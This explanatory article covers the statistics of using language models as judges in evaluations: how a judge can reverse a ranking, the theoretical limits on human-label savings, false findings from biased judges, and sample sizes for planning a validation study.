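A developer may have only older models to judge a new one. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that such a judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose two systems and a judge answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. System A gets 90 right, system B gets 95 right, and the judge gets 85 right, all of which both systems also get right. If the judge's answers serve as the key, A scores 95%, because it matches the judge on those 85 questions and on the 10 that A gets wrong. B scores only 90%, because its correct answers to 10 questions that the judge gets wrong are counted as errors.

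Human labels can correct this, but the researchers prove that the judge then saves at most half of them. Let $b$ be the share of the system's outputs that are truly good, and $A$ the judge's raw agreement with the human labels. If $0.5 \le A \le b$, then $r^2 \le 0.5$, so each label is worth at most two. The idea of the proof is that the judge makes at least as many mistakes as it is trying to find:

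1. Divide the outputs by verdict, and let $R$ be the share of good outputs in each group. The variance of the human labels within a group is $R(1-R)$. The average of this over the groups, divided by the total variance $b(1-b)$, is $1 - r^2$.
2. Someone who knew only the verdict could guess the more common label in each group, and would be wrong at a rate equal to the smaller of $R$ and $1-R$. $R(1-R)$ is at least half of that error rate, because the larger of the two is at least ½.
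3. No such guess can have an overall error rate below $1-b$. Following the judge gives an error rate of $1-A$, which is at least $1-b$ by assumption, and calling everything good gives exactly $1-b$. The remaining options, reversing the judge or calling everything bad, are wrong at least half the time.
4. The average variance within the groups is therefore at least $(1-b)/2$, and

$$1 - r^2 \;\ge\; \frac{(1-b)/2}{b(1-b)} = \frac{1}{2b} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}$$

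For a system with accuracy $b = 0.9$, each human label can be worth at most $2b = 1.8$ labels used without a judge. Suppose 90 of 100 outputs are good and 10 are bad, and the judge makes 10 errors. If it rejects all 10 bad outputs and 10 good ones, each label is worth 1.8. If it instead accepts five bad outputs and rejects five good ones, it still makes 10 errors, but each label is worth only 1.25.

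Another theorem shows that, with pass-or-fail scores and randomly drawn labels, no unbiased method can do better than prediction-powered inference with the best weight, unless it also uses information about the individual prompts. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that return a probability instead of a verdict, but that limit applies only to prediction-powered inference itself.

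They then calculated the largest possible saving on real data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, adding a judge made each label worth less than two labels without one, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the value approached two for some systems but never reached it. The theorem doesn't cover comparisons between evenly matched systems, because $b$ is about 0.5 there and any useful judge has higher agreement than that. But a judge that agrees with people on 85% of such comparisons, with its errors split evenly, has a correlation of 0.7, which only about halves the number of labels needed.

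The experiments used models from 2024, but the theorem holds for any model that meets its conditions. How much it limits the reduction in human labels depends on whether judging is as hard as answering. If the judge makes only a fifth as many mistakes as the system, the maximum reduction rises from a factor of two to a factor of ten. This can happen when the judge has a reference answer, when developers have trained it for the task, or when the system is weak. Drawing labels separately from different groups of outputs rarely raised the reduction above a factor of two for the strongest models.

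### How high agreement can lead to false findings

Many researchers measure a judge's agreement with people on a small sample and, if it is high, run their statistics on the judge's raw verdicts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated what happens when two groups are equally good but the judge is biased. For scores from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, the range researchers call "almost perfect". They fell to the expected 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.

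An invented example shows how this can happen. Two systems are equally good, but a judge adds 0.2 points to one system's scores because its answers are longer. True quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the judge scores 500 answers from each system:

| | Precise judge | Noisy judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the judge's random errors | 0.5 | 2 |
| Correlation with true quality | 0.89 | 0.45 |
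| Chance of a significant false difference | 81% | 29% |

Both judges have the same bias, but the noisy judge's random errors usually hide it. Smaller random errors raise agreement, but they also let a small bias become statistically significant. With pass-or-fail labels, a higher kappa lowered the false positive rate in Arawjo's simulations, but the rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81 when the bias was strong. The exact rates depend on the biases he simulated. For judges without bias, the rate stayed at 5%.

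Arawjo also gives an example with real scores, using 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics for which trained raters' scores didn't differ significantly (p = 0.47). Six AI judges scored the essays, and he averaged their scores. On 30 essays per topic, the average had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the raters, which counts as "substantial" agreement. But a standard test on the judges' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly. The judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06.

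With prediction-powered inference, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo redrew the 30 labelled essays 300 times, the corrected analysis would have produced a publishable false finding in 3.7% of draws, the same rate as an analysis of the human labels alone. He had chosen the topics because their true scores were almost equal, so the case shows that a validated judge can mislead a careful researcher, but not how often that happens.

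Arawjo's free software, evalstats, applies the correction to nine common statistical tests. It also chooses methods suited to samples of fewer than 100 items, where the usual ones can fail. If a system gets 19 of 20 questions right, the textbook formula gives an interval from 85% to an impossible 105%. The Wilson interval, which evalstats uses for pass-or-fail scores, runs from 76% to 99%. He advises against bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the data, because most kinds were too narrow for samples this small. In a test of eight prompts on 20 items, choosing the top scorer missed the best prompt 43% of the time. The software would rarely have identified a best prompt from so few items, but with 80 items it ruled out the worst prompt 97% of the time.

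Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system, and the software does not run the correction with fewer than 15. He considers a judge worth using if $r^2$ is at least 0.4, but not if it is below 0.2. Thirty labels are very few for most purposes. With an $r^2$ of 0.4 and 300 judged outputs, they give about the same precision as 47 human labels without a judge. If the system is right half the time, the interval is still about 14 percentage points either way.

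He also insists on correcting the results however high the agreement is. Even when one system leads by 30 points, a developer needs human labels to know whether the bias is smaller than the lead.

### Planning a validation study

Suppose the developer of a customer-service bot wants to know what share of its replies are acceptable:

1. Decide how precise the result must be. With human labels alone, an interval of $d$ either way takes $n = (1.96/d)^2\,\theta(1-\theta)$ labels. For a share near 50% and an interval of 5 points either way, that is 385.
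2. Finish adjusting the judge's instructions on a separate set of replies. If the developer adjusts them to fit the study's own labels, the judge will seem more accurate than it is.
3. Label 50 randomly drawn replies and calculate $r$. This gives only a rough figure. If $r$ is 0.7 in the pilot, its true value could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8, so it is safer to plan for 0.5. The pilot labels count towards the total if the judge doesn't change afterwards.
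4. Find the number of labels needed, assuming many verdicts:

| Interval | Human labels alone | $r$ = 0.5 | $r$ = 0.7 | $r$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ± 10 points | 97 | 73 | 49 | 19 |
| ± 5 points | 385 | 289 | 196 | 73 |
| ± 3 points | 1,068 | 801 | 545 | 203 |

5. Draw the remaining replies at random from the ones the study is about, and have people label them without seeing the verdicts.
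6. Recalculate $r$ on all the labels and apply the correction. Report the uncorrected score, the human labels' own average and the corrected score with its interval. If $r^2$ is below 0.2, use the human labels alone.

Comparing two versions of the bot takes more labels. If both versions score near 50%, the developer needs about 1,570 human labels for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, or about 800 with a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the human labels. For a difference of 10 points, the figures are about 390 and 200. Having both versions answer the same questions reduces these numbers, because some questions are easy or hard for both. If the human labels for the two versions have a correlation of 0.5, the numbers fall by half.

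A developer testing many systems should label a new random sample of outputs for each one, unless there is good reason to think the judge's error rates are the same across systems. Estimating the error rates once and reusing them can take far fewer labels. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, about 220 labels, half of them on good outputs, would give every system scoring near 50% an interval of 5 points either way. Prediction-powered inference would take about 140 new labels for each system, or 1,400 for ten systems. But if the judge's specificity on one system were really 0.8, reusing the estimates would make that system's corrected score 6 points too high. Reliably detecting such a drop takes about 200 bad outputs from each of the two systems being compared. When half the outputs are bad, that means labelling about 400 outputs per system, more than the 385 needed to measure its score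 to within 5 points without a judge.
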